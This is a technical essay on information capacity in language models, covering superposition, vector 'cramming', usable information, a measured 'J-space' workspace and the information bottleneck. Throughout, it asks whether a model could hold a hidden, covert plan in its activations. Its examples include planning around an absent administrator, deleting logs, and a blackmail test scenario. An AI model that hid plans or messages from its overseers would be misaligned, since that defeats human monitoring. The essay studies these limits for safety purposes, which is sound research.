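This is some evidence for a limit well below the storage ceiling, but the estimate is uncertain. Converting to zeros and ones loses detail, so the estimate may miss some information, while summing the entropies of bits that are not fully independent overstates the total.

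### Storing features and computing with them

Models can represent more features than they have dimensions. They do this by superposition, which means giving features directions that overlap slightly.

Shi and colleagues work out in full the simplest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose "dog" adds 1 to a number and "cat" subtracts 1. A reader that outputs "dog" when the number is positive and "cat" when it is negative makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, this happens in one text in 10,000, and the reader recovers 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. A linear reader, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another, recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

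The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the list of possible features can be extremely long. Far fewer can be active at once, because their overlaps add up. If a decoder searches for the smallest set of features that explains the vector, the width needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. With a fixed linear decoder, it grows almost with the square of that number, so twice as many active features need nearly four times the width. These widths guarantee recovery for every possible combination of active features, and a network that tolerates occasional errors may need less.

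Planning also requires computing with features. An agent might have to combine "the administrator is away" with "the logs are deleted tonight" to reach a conclusion that follows from neither alone. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can compute far fewer features than it can represent. Their network has to compute m logical ANDs, each of which is true if both features of a particular pair are active. The weights have to specify which pairs to combine, and because there are so many possible lists of pairs, this takes on the order of m log m bits. A network with n neurons in each of a few layers has on the order of n² weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, it can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, while n neurons can represent exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also constructed a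 network that comes close to this limit.

Ignoring constant factors, the limit for 8,192 neurons is about 5 million features. The limit concerns how many different features the weights can be set up to compute, not how much the activations contain at one moment, so it does not bound a plan. It also applies only to a design that must be able to handle any list of pairs.

A network built for one particular list can be smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the list of all possible pairs. Each neuron in the network receives a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that receive both A and B shows whether both are present, because the average dilutes activations caused by other features. For m features, the network needs about √m neurons, up to logarithmic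 factors. These factors can be huge: in the easier version, where the inputs are not in superposition, Shi and colleagues put one of them at 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore describes how the number of neurons grows with m, but we can infer little from it about models of today's size.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a feature can be present in a vector but useless for the next step. A linear reader may detect each of two features without error, yet no linear reader can detect their combination, even after another layer of processing, because the gap between "present" and "absent" is too narrow.

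### How much text fits into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from a single vector. They kept the model's weights fixed, put a separate vector in front of each text, and adjusted that vector in many small steps until the model predicted the text from it.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from books using a single vector, with more than 99 per cent of them correct. With random words, the maximum was 792 tokens. The two results are nearly the same in bits. Kuratov and colleagues added up the surprisal of every token (how improbable the model rated it, in bits) and found that the vector reduced the total by about 4,870 bits for the books and 4,540 for the random words. Ordinary prose is easier to predict, so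 the vector has to supply fewer bits per token and can hold more tokens.

Even so, the vectors held far less information than their size in bits would allow. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, a vector consists of 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits, and the saving was about 2,120 bits. That is roughly one bit per number, as much as a Gaussian channel carries per use at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. Capacity grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, and sixteen vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens.

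The scoring was lenient, because the model always received the correct preceding text before predicting the next token. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, made the model continue from its own output instead. Average accuracy on the 1,568-token texts fell to 40 per cent, because one early mistake disrupts everything after it. They then lengthened each text one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens on average, with a saving of about 4,390 bits, so the original estimate was close.

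How much a vector holds depends on the network that reads it. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, one vector held 119 tokens on average. With eight layers it held 625, and with all 36 it held 774.

In these experiments the model reconstructs the text over many forward passes and can read what it has already written. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) showed that a model can also produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass from two trained vectors, but only one token from a single vector. Bondarenko and Palkin (2026) found in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* that one of the two vectors tends to carry more of the meaning.

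An outside program with full access to the model's weights searched for each of these vectors, so they do not show that a model can hide 4,000 bits of strategy in one vector. To hide a plan, a model must write the vector as well as read it, and networks are much worse at writing. Kuratov and colleagues report that methods in which a network does the compressing rarely fit more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. The search could also use every dimension, whereas a plan in the workspace can use only the J-space.

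Being able to recite a text also doesn't mean a model can reason with it. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a full passage, preceded by a vector that encoded the same passage. Adding the vector reduced the model's accuracy at choosing the right continuation from 62 to 41 per cent, where guessing gives 25. On a test that required written answers, it reduced accuracy almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

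### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader into account. Let Y be what the reader wants to know and X what it sees. Let V be the set of prediction rules it is able to apply, each of which assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any rule f in V can achieve

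I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the reader's average surprise at Y when it has access to X and uses the best rule in V, the set of rules available to it. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without access to X. The usable information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the mutual information. If V is a certain set of linear rules, the usable information is proportional to the share of variance in Y that a linear fit explains.

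Suppose X is a pair of fair coin tosses and Y is whether they match. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear reader, which can only take a weighted sum of the two tosses, does no better than chance, so its usable information is 0. If an earlier layer computes whether the coins match and writes the result into the vector, the usable information for the same reader rises to 1 bit.

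Processing can raise usable information, even though the data processing inequality means it can never raise mutual information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing adds no new information but makes existing information easier to use. A reader with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that such a reader finds two representations equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless until decrypted.

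A vector can become more useful as it loses information. When Cho and colleagues gave Llama more worked examples of a task, the estimated entropy of its final hidden state fell while its accuracy rose. They suggest that the examples help the model discard information irrelevant to the task.

Written memory shows a similar gap between the information it could hold and what an agent can use. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that the facts an agent had to remember in one benchmark came to between 110 and 281 bits, which would fit into 7 to 17 tokens at about 17 bits per token. The number of tokens needed in practice depends on which encodings the agent can decode, and a reliable encoding may need many more.

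### Which capacity the argument needs

The argument from limited capacity needs an upper bound on the information the model itself can use. Measuring what a human or a simple classifier can read from the workspace does not provide that bound, because the model may be able to read more. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of hidden messages on this asymmetry between readers. It defines a message as steganographic if it is worth more to a receiver who knows the code than to an equally capable reader who does not. In the paper's example, a message in French has no usable information for readers who understand only English.

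Measuring usable information does not provide the bound either. H_V(Y|X) depends on the best rule in V, which training a classifier may not find. The information the classifier extracts is therefore only a lower bound on the usable information, while SIZE requires an upper bound. Xu and colleagues prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate if V is not too complex, but their guarantee assumes that training finds the best rule for that sample.

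Experiments that degrade the channel come closer to measuring how much information a model uses. If a model works as well with 8 bits per number as with 16, it was evidently not relying much on the other 8. But these experiments usually measure average loss over ordinary text. If a plan depended on the discarded bits but mattered in only one conversation in a million, losing it would hardly change that average.

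A proven limit in bits would be stronger, because it would hold for every reader that can match the overall frequencies of Y without any input. Such a reader's usable information cannot exceed the mutual information, which cannot exceed the channel's capacity.

The known limits of this kind are far too high to support SIZE. Numerical precision allows tens of thousands of bits per position, and the compression experiments show that an 8-billion-weight model can extract more than 4,000 bits from one vector, several times the size of the 1,000-bit strategy in the earlier illustration. SIZE therefore requires the J-space to be a much narrower channel than the residual stream that contains it.

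## The size of the workspace in concepts and in bits

The evidence for a narrow channel comes mainly from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues counted how many J-lens directions are active at one token position and layer, and tested how many words or tasks the J-space can hold at once.

### Counting active directions

Occupancy is the number of active directions. For each activation, a search procedure looks for the few J-lens vectors whose positively weighted sum is closest to it. It starts with one vector and adds more, each of which reduces the remaining error.

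Even meaningless vectors reduce the error slightly, because some of 100,000 random directions will point roughly the right way. To decide when to stop adding vectors, Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the J-lens vectors with an equally large set of random directions. Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors added before the next one reduces the error less than another random one would. Suppose that another random direction would remove 0.15 per cent of the error at some stage of the search. If the 25th J-lens vector removes 0.16 per cent and the 26th removes 0.14, the occupancy is 25.

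Occupancy was close to zero in the first third of the network. It then rose to a median of around 25 across token positions and stayed near that level through the workspace layers.

The researchers measured the J-space's share of the variance in a similar way. They took the variance explained by a number of J-lens vectors equal to the median occupancy and subtracted what the random directions could explain. The remaining share never exceeded 10 per cent.

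A small share of the variance can still carry many bits, as the earlier example of a thousand weak signals showed, and it can strongly affect what the model reports. When Sonnet 4.5 had to name something it had thought of, such as a sport, the part of the concept's representation inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

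### Few active directions, many dimensions

These figures mean that the J-space is sparse, with only a few of its directions active at once, not that it has only about 25 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues measured how many dimensions it takes to capture most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. A few are enough in the early layers, but from about layer 38 the vectors spread across most of the residual stream's dimensions.

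The 25 directions active at one token position come from a larger set and may be quite different from those active at the next. The ablation experiments therefore had to pick the ten most active directions afresh at every position.

This distinction affects capacity because, if the same 25 directions were always active, only their strengths could carry information. In the J-space, which directions are active also carries information, and there are many to choose from. The researchers also analysed the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of learned features. Up to about 15 per cent of these features were aligned with the J-space, even excluding those that merely prompt the next token. In a dictionary of a million features, that would be up to about 150,000.

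The definition of the J-space usually sets a limit of 25 vectors. This limit comes from the measured occupancy, and the researchers call it somewhat arbitrary. The J-space therefore holds at most 25 concepts by definition, which does not show that the model cannot hold more.

### How many words fit

Several active directions can belong to one idea. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its J-lens readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it was among the 25 highest-ranked words in at least one workspace layer.

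When the words in a list were unrelated, the workspace at any comma held only about six of those already read. The number stayed the same as the list went on because older words dropped out. A single layer held only one or two words, but the total was higher because different layers held different words.

When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including words that the model had not read yet. It cannot have been remembering those. The researchers conclude that the model represents the shared category through the words that belong to it. (All 80 could count as present only because the test combined many layers, since no more than 25 words can be in the top 25 of one layer.)

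The contents of the J-space also changed quickly. When colours followed eight animals, they dominated the readout after a single colour word. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the switch to the next, but within a block, words stayed present long after the model had read them. A new topic, rather than the passage of time, clears the J-space.

This is a problem for an agent that wants to keep a secret plan in its workspace while it works on something else. It would have to recover the plan after each change of topic, either by retrieving it from another store or by working it out again.

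But the list experiments do not show how much the model could hold if it had to. The model was only reading, and it didn't need to keep old words in the J-space when attention could retrieve them later. Someone reading a shopping list aloud may have only the last few items in mind, but could remember more if they knew the list was about to be taken away.

### Doing two things at once

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while concentrating on either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation, 3² − 2.

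The two concepts hardly interfered with each other. At tokens where one was among the top ten words of the readout, the other was too in 46 per cent of cases, compared with the 53 per cent expected if the two were independent. A concept and the result of the calculation appeared together in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with an expected 29 per cent. For example, citrus words appeared at the token "ook" in "crookedly", and the answer appeared at "on".

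Alternating in this way moderately reduced how often the answer appeared in the readout. The answer reached the top five words at some point in the response in 95 per cent of trials when the calculation was the only extra task, and in 72 per cent when the model also had to think about a concept. The model never had to state the answer, so these figures don't measure how often the model could have used it.

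Planning is more like calculating than like thinking about oranges, so there may be less room for planning than the count of 25 suggests. However, the model in the experiment mostly avoided the conflict by using different tokens for the two tasks, and a model that writes thousands of tokens has thousands of opportunities to do this.

### From concepts to bits

How many bits does it take to specify which concepts are active? The answer depends on four assumptions:

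- The vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each with its own J-lens vector.
- Every set of active tokens is possible and equally likely.
- A token is either active or inactive, and its strength does not matter.
- The active tokens have no order and no relations to one another.

Picking one token out of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so picking 25 in sequence takes 415.2 bits. Since the order does not matter, we subtract log₂(25!) = 83.7 bits, where 25! is the number of ways to arrange 25 items. That leaves about 332 bits. In the last column of the table, we drop the third assumption and let each token have any of 16 strengths, which adds 4 bits per token.

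| Active concepts | Where the number comes from | Bits | Bits with 16 strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | median occupancy at one layer | 332 | 432 |
| 6 | unrelated words across all workspace layers | 90 | 114 |
| 2 | unrelated words at one layer, higher figure | 32 | 40 |
| 1 | unrelated words at one layer, lower figure | 17 | 21 |

The largest of these figures is less than a tenth of the roughly 4,400 to 4,900 bits that an 8-billion-weight model could extract from a specially trained vector. If these figures were upper limits, the 1,000-bit strategy from the earlier example would not fit into the workspace. A ten-step plan of 30 bits would just fit into two concepts if the model had a code that assigned a different pair of words to each plan.

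The size of the vocabulary makes little difference to the estimate, and less than the other assumptions do. With 150,000 possible concepts instead of 100,000, the estimate for 25 active concepts rises from 332 to 346 bits.

Strength almost certainly carries some information, because doubling the strength of a swap changed answers that the same swap had not changed at normal strength. The number of levels the model can distinguish is unknown. With 256 levels instead of 16, the figure would be 532 bits.

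The workspace would hold more bits if it also recorded the order of its concepts and the relations between them. Copying the files and then deleting the logs is a different plan from doing the same things in reverse. If the workspace recorded the order of its 25 concepts, we would add back the 83.7 bits we subtracted. Dawlah and colleagues found almost no information about who did what to whom in the J-space part of the activations, so any such structure may lie outside the J-space.

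The count leaves out concepts that have no one-word name. Gurnee and colleagues built an "oracle lens" for Haiku 4.5 to find them. One model proposes short phrases, a second converts each phrase into a vector, and the procedure then looks for the mixture of these vectors closest to the activation. Applied at the end of an ordinary email in a test scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, the lens produced phrases such as "personal leverage over him". Specifying ten arbitrary four-token phrases would take about 640 bits, but the true figure is much lower because most four-token sequences are meaningless.

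The capacity of one position also depends on whether we count one layer or all of them. The workspace covers 14 of the 25 sampled layers. If each layer held its own independent set of 25 concepts, the total would be about 4,600 bits. The list experiments suggest that the layers overlap a great deal, since one or two words per layer added up to only about six words in total.

Redundancy lowers these figures. The vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, such as "Dog", "DOG", " dog" and "chien", which Butlin and colleagues mention. If every concept had four such versions, there would be only 25,000 distinct concepts, and 25 of them would take 282 bits. Related concepts also tend to appear together, which makes some sets far more likely than others. Naming 80 arbitrary tokens takes about 934 bits, but 10 bits are enough if the model is representing "animals" and there are 1,024 possible categories.

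The visible task will take up much of the remaining workspace. A model debugging a program needs to hold information about the program there, which leaves less room for a secret plan.

### Comparison with human working memory

Estimates of human working memory are typically three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that 25 concepts is far more and might not produce the strong interference between tasks that people experience. They suspect that the method inflates the number. Many of the 25 concepts are redundant or describe different aspects of one object or scene, so it may be better to think of the J-space as containing a single "state of mind". After seeing the list experiments, they added that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas, one or two per layer and about six in total. That is much closer to the human figure,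 although they consider it unclear whether the limits are similar.

Similar numbers can have different causes. In the N-back task, a standard test of working memory, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They do worse as N grows, and they often wrongly accept lures, which are letters that match at the wrong distance. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) found the same pattern in 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. When N was 2, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79 per cent of lures that were one place off, but only 4 per cent of other letters that did not match.

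The whole series stays available to the models through attention, so they do not run out of memory. Gong trained a simple classifier on their activations. For N = 2, it distinguished true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers did so only slightly better than chance, which shows that the models had information they did not use.

Gong then weakened the representations of all earlier letters except the correct one. This improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, became better at 3-back than it normally was at 2-back. The intervention requires knowing the correct letter in advance, so it isn't a practical way to improve the models, but it shows that the limit came from interference when the models used the information, not from a lack of storage.

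The limits in the list experiments could have a similar cause, though nobody has shown this. If they do, training could change them. Rewarding a model for handling many unrelated items at once might enlarge its usable workspace without adding dimensions. In Gong's experiments, removing interference helped larger models more, which suggests that they had more unused information.

### Upper bound or instrument reading

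None of the figures in the table is the upper bound that SIZE requires. The 25 is a median, and it excludes any direction that improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. A signal too weak to meet that threshold can still be useful to a network that has learned its location.

The J-lens is also incomplete. Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from the true workspace, if there is one, and warn that counting J-lens directions may underestimate what that workspace holds. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and report others that are not there, and he is not convinced by every detail of the study's account of how the J-space is structured.

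In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) study models that run the same layers several times for each token, and show that measured occupancy can depend on how the lens is set up. A J-lens connects each layer to a later target layer, and it becomes less reliable as the distance between them grows. If the targets are unevenly spaced, occupancy can seem to change with depth when only the quality of the readings has changed. When they controlled for this distance, occupancy in a model called Huginn stayed level through all sixteen passes.

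Allowing more directions may not capture what the lens misses. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), swapping one activation for another reduced a model's acceptance rate from 47 per cent to zero. Swapping only the J-space part left the rate at 45 to 47 per cent, whether the researchers allowed 5 directions or 200, while swapping only the rest reduced it to zero every time. Counting J-lens directions would therefore have missed information that affected the model's behaviour. This separation was specific to the J-lens, and the task may not require deliberate planning, so the result does not show that plans are held outside the workspace.

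The workspace probably still has some limit. Unrelated words displace one another, new topics replace old ones, and a calculation leaves little room for other content at the same token. These results support competition for a scarce resource, but they do not measure its capacity in bits. The 332 bits describe what the J-lens detects at a typical position in one layer, under generous assumptions about how varied the contents are. A defender of SIZE who wants a ceiling for every input and every way of encoding a plan can still cite only the far higher limit set by numerical precision.

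## The information bottleneck: the theory and what it claims about deep learning

No one has proven a ceiling on the workspace's capacity, but a defender of SIZE can still cite the information-bottleneck theory as a reason to expect that the workspace holds little. If training makes a deep network discard whatever its task does not require, a representation might contain almost nothing hidden, however many bits it could hold in principle.

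### Keeping only what predicts the target

The theory grew out of a method for summarising data. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked which part of the information in a signal is relevant. A transcript of speech contains far fewer bits than a recording. It is a good summary for someone who wants to know the speaker's words, but useless for recognising the voice. Relevance therefore depends on a second variable, the one we want to predict.

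Call the signal X, the target Y and the summary T. A rule p(t|x) gives the probability of each summary t for each signal x, and T depends on nothing but X and chance. The method looks for the rule that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about the signal, which should be small. The second contains the number of bits T provides about the target, which should be large, and β sets how much those bits count relative to the first term. At β = 5, one bit about the target counts as much as five bits about the signal. At β = 0, every signal gets the same summary, and as β grows, T keeps finer detail. One can also cap I(X;T) at R bits and maximise I(T;Y), which *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) describes as an equivalent problem.

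For example, suppose an observer makes a daily entry, X, in a weather log. The entry records whether the barometer is rising or falling, in blue or black ink chosen at random. If all four combinations are equally likely, X has an entropy of 2 bits. Y is whether the next day is wet or dry. The barometer predicts Y correctly 89 per cent of the time, and the ink colour is unrelated to Y. X therefore provides half a bit of information about Y, just as a wire that flips 11 per cent of its digits carries half a bit per digit.

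| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Score at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| barometer and ink | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| barometer only | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| ink only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest score is the best, so of these four summaries the method picks the one that drops the ink.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the best rule always satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)

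D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast based on the summary is from the forecast based on the full signal. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The signal affects the result only through p(y|x), its forecast for Y. Two entries that record a falling barometer give the same forecast whatever the ink colour, so the rule treats them alike. If the observer had hidden a message in the ink colours, the summary would not contain it.

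### The trade-off curve

T can also keep a blurred version of the barometer reading. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the solution for two-valued variables like these. The best summary copies the reading but gets it wrong with some probability q, so that

I(X;T) = 1 − h(q)

I(T;Y) = 1 − h(p + q − 2pq)

Here h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, and p = 0.11 is how often the barometer misleads. Varying q traces out the trade-off curve:

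| How often T gets the reading wrong | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| never | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The curve shows the most that any summary can provide about the weather for a given number of bits kept about the log entry. A summary that keeps 0.5 bits about the entry provides at most 0.29 bits about the weather. The first 0.19 bits about the entry add up to 0.11 bits about the weather, while the last 0.08 bits add only 0.02. The curve is flat beyond 1 bit because the remaining information in the entry is only about the ink.

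Each value of β corresponds to the point where the curve's slope is 1/β. At β = 5 the best summary copies the barometer almost perfectly. At β = 2 it gets the reading wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and below about 1.64 it keeps nothing. A bottleneck can therefore discard relevant information too, if keeping it would add more bits about X than β times the bits it would add about Y. For any data, keeping information never helps when β is 1 or less, because T can never contain more bits about Y than about X.

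*The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) shows that a fast method for solving the general information bottleneck problem is unlikely to exist, and notes that exact curves are known in only a handful of cases.

### Layers as a chain of summaries

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the method to neural networks. In a simple network, each layer reads only the layer before it, so the layers form a chain of summaries T₁, T₂ and so on. The data processing inequality then gives

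I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

If one layer loses information about the target, no later layer can recover it. Information about the input also cannot increase from one layer to the next.

Each layer can thus be plotted as a point on a graph called the information plane, with coordinates I(X;T) and I(T;Y). An ideal layer lies on the trade-off curve, which marks the limit of what any layer can achieve. It has discarded detail about the input but kept the information needed to predict the target.

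Compression is meant to help a network generalise, which means performing well on examples outside the training data. A network that keeps every detail of its input can learn coincidences in those data. Tishby and Zaslavsky used error bounds that grow with the number of different summaries a layer distinguishes, which is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T). They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization".

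This described what a good network should do. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training methods reached the optimum, although they expected the layers of trained networks to move towards it. They hoped others would design training methods to close the gap.

### Two phases of training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made the stronger claim that ordinary training already compresses. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, they tested this on networks small enough for both coordinates to be calculated directly. The input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible patterns, and the output was yes or no. The networks had up to seven layers between input and output, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron applied the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

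The 12 digits stood for points on a sphere, and rotating the sphere did not change the correct answer. The patterns therefore fell into 64 groups, and a network needed only the group to determine the answer. Identifying one of 64 groups takes at most 6 bits, so a layer could discard at least half of the 12 bits in the input without losing relevant information.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 equal intervals, or bins. Two input patterns counted as the same value of T if each neuron in the layer fell into the same bin for both. The network always responds to a given pattern in the same way, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned values. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 patterns land in different combinations of bins, and 1 bit if they split equally between two combinations.

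Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, typically on 85 per cent of the patterns, and plotted every layer on the information plane. During the fitting phase, the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the correct answer. Over thousands of further passes, I(X;T), the information the layers held about the input, fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase. The layers ended up on or very close to the theoretical curve.

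The training objective did not explicitly reward compression, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for its cause in stochastic gradient descent, the training algorithm that adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. At first, the batches mostly push the weights in similar directions. After about 350 passes through the data, the error is small and the differences between batches dominate, so the weights move almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement scrambles information the network does not need for a low error, while keeping the error low preserves the relevant information.

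They also believed that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit, that is, fit their training data at the expense of new cases. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, includes a theorem to support this. With m training examples, and leaving out a small term for statistical confidence,

(generalisation gap)² ≤ 2^I(X;T) / 2m

The gap is the difference between the error on the training examples and the expected error. Removing one bit from the representation improves the bound as much as doubling the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a representation of 10 bits, the gap is at most 0.23. Either compressing the representation to 7 bits or increasing the number of examples to 80,000 lowers this limit to 0.08. The theorem covers typical inputs with very many dimensions. Shwartz-Ziv also warns that a network learns its representation from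 the same examples, which can lead to considerable overfitting, but he argues that the random wandering prevents this.

The link between compression and generalisation did not always hold in the 2017 experiments. When the networks trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the correct answer. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) later proved that limiting I(X;T) can control a network's performance on new data but is not necessary for it.

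Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found the same two phases with a second artificial task. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they checked only the behaviour of the training algorithm, not the information in the layers, and they wrote that larger problems still needed testing. The idea became widely known anyway, and Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) presented it as helping to explain the success of deep learning and possibly how human brains learn. Other researchers then failed to find the compression phase in some networks, and *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) reports that compression can accompany better or worse generalisation, depending on the network and the data. However, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports both phases in the training of language models.

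### A bottleneck enforced by noise

An engineer who wants a bottleneck does not have to wait for one to arise. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, built one into the network and its training objective. For each input x, the first part of the network produces a mean and a spread for every number in the summary z, and the program draws z at random from the resulting bell curves. The second part, q(y|z), predicts the target from this noisy summary. Training minimises the average of

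−log q(y|z) + β D[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises the network when the distribution of z for a given input differs from a fixed distribution r(z). If the two matched for every input, the penalty would be zero and z would contain no information about the input. The average of D is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so a low average guarantees that z contains little information about the input. Here β multiplies the compression term instead of the prediction term, so a larger β means more compression, the reverse of the original convention.

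On handwritten digits, the method reduced the error rate from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent. The best results came when z held between about 10 and 100 bits about each image. Errors rose sharply when z held less than 3.3 bits, the number needed to tell ten digits apart.

Alemi and colleagues then took an existing network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and added a bottleneck, which is a noisy layer with a penalty on the information it keeps. The best version kept only about 45 bits per image and was right 80.12 per cent of the time. With the noisy layer but no penalty, the network kept more than 10,000 bits per image and was right 78.87 per cent of the time. A penalty can therefore remove thousands of bits that a network does not need, nearly all of what it holds, without reducing accuracy.

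Even 45 bits is more than the task requires. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most 10 bits, which leaves up to 35 for other details of the image, compared with the 30 bits that the ten-step plan in the first section took.

The noise in this network is part of the computation, so any information it removes is lost to every later layer. In the tanh networks, researchers measure compression after the fact, and the measurement depends on bins that the networks themselves do not use. But training with noise only penalizes information and sets no fixed limit on it. The penalty is averaged over the training data, so if one input in a million used 1,000 extra bits, the average would rise by only 0.001 bits.

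### What the argument from limited capacity would borrow

For hidden plans, the useful part of the theory is the claim that training removes whatever the task does not need, which leaves little room for anything hidden. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a precise version of the second half. Let n be a nuisance, meaning something that affects the input but is independent of the target, such as the colour of the ink. If T keeps everything that X reveals about Y, then

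I(T;n) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the information in T beyond what the task requires. A summary with both barometer and ink has 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits to spare, which is enough to record the ink colour, while one with the barometer alone has only 0.5 bits to spare, which is not enough.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and its input also names the administrator on duty tonight, which is irrelevant to the fix. If training had compressed the agent's representations as far as the task allows, they would not contain the administrator's name, and the agent could not take it into account when planning.

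The inequality doesn't establish whether training compresses that far. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees an optimal bottleneck and that representations may retain information irrelevant to the prediction. Irrelevance is also a demanding condition for a language model, which learns to predict text of every kind, because almost any detail in its input might help with some later word. The administrator's name would therefore probably count as relevant. If training rewards the results of a covert strategy, the information that strategy depends on is relevant by definition, and compression would preserve it.

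Some plans would not show up in I(X;T). Mutual information measures how T varies with the input, so a strategy that the weights produce in the same form for every input adds zero bits, however complex it is.

Even complete compression would not be a capacity limit. I(X;T) measures the information a layer holds about the network's usual inputs, while capacity is the most it could hold. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) gives this maximum as log₂ of the number of values T can take. The last hidden layer in the tanh experiment had two neurons with 30 bins each, so it could take 900 values and its capacity was 9.8 bits. If training sorted all inputs into two equal clusters, the layer would hold 1 bit, but its capacity would still be 9.8 bits, and further training could use the rest. Achille and Soatto likewise note that a representation with as little information as possible may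 still have many dimensions.

They also prove a version for layers that receive limited information. If at most C bits pass from one layer to the next, and the second layer still contains everything the task needs, the second layer can hold at most C − I(X;Y) bits about any nuisance. The proof requires the layers to form a chain. When connections skip layers, as in a transformer, individual layers may not form a chain, but the blocks that those connections span still do.

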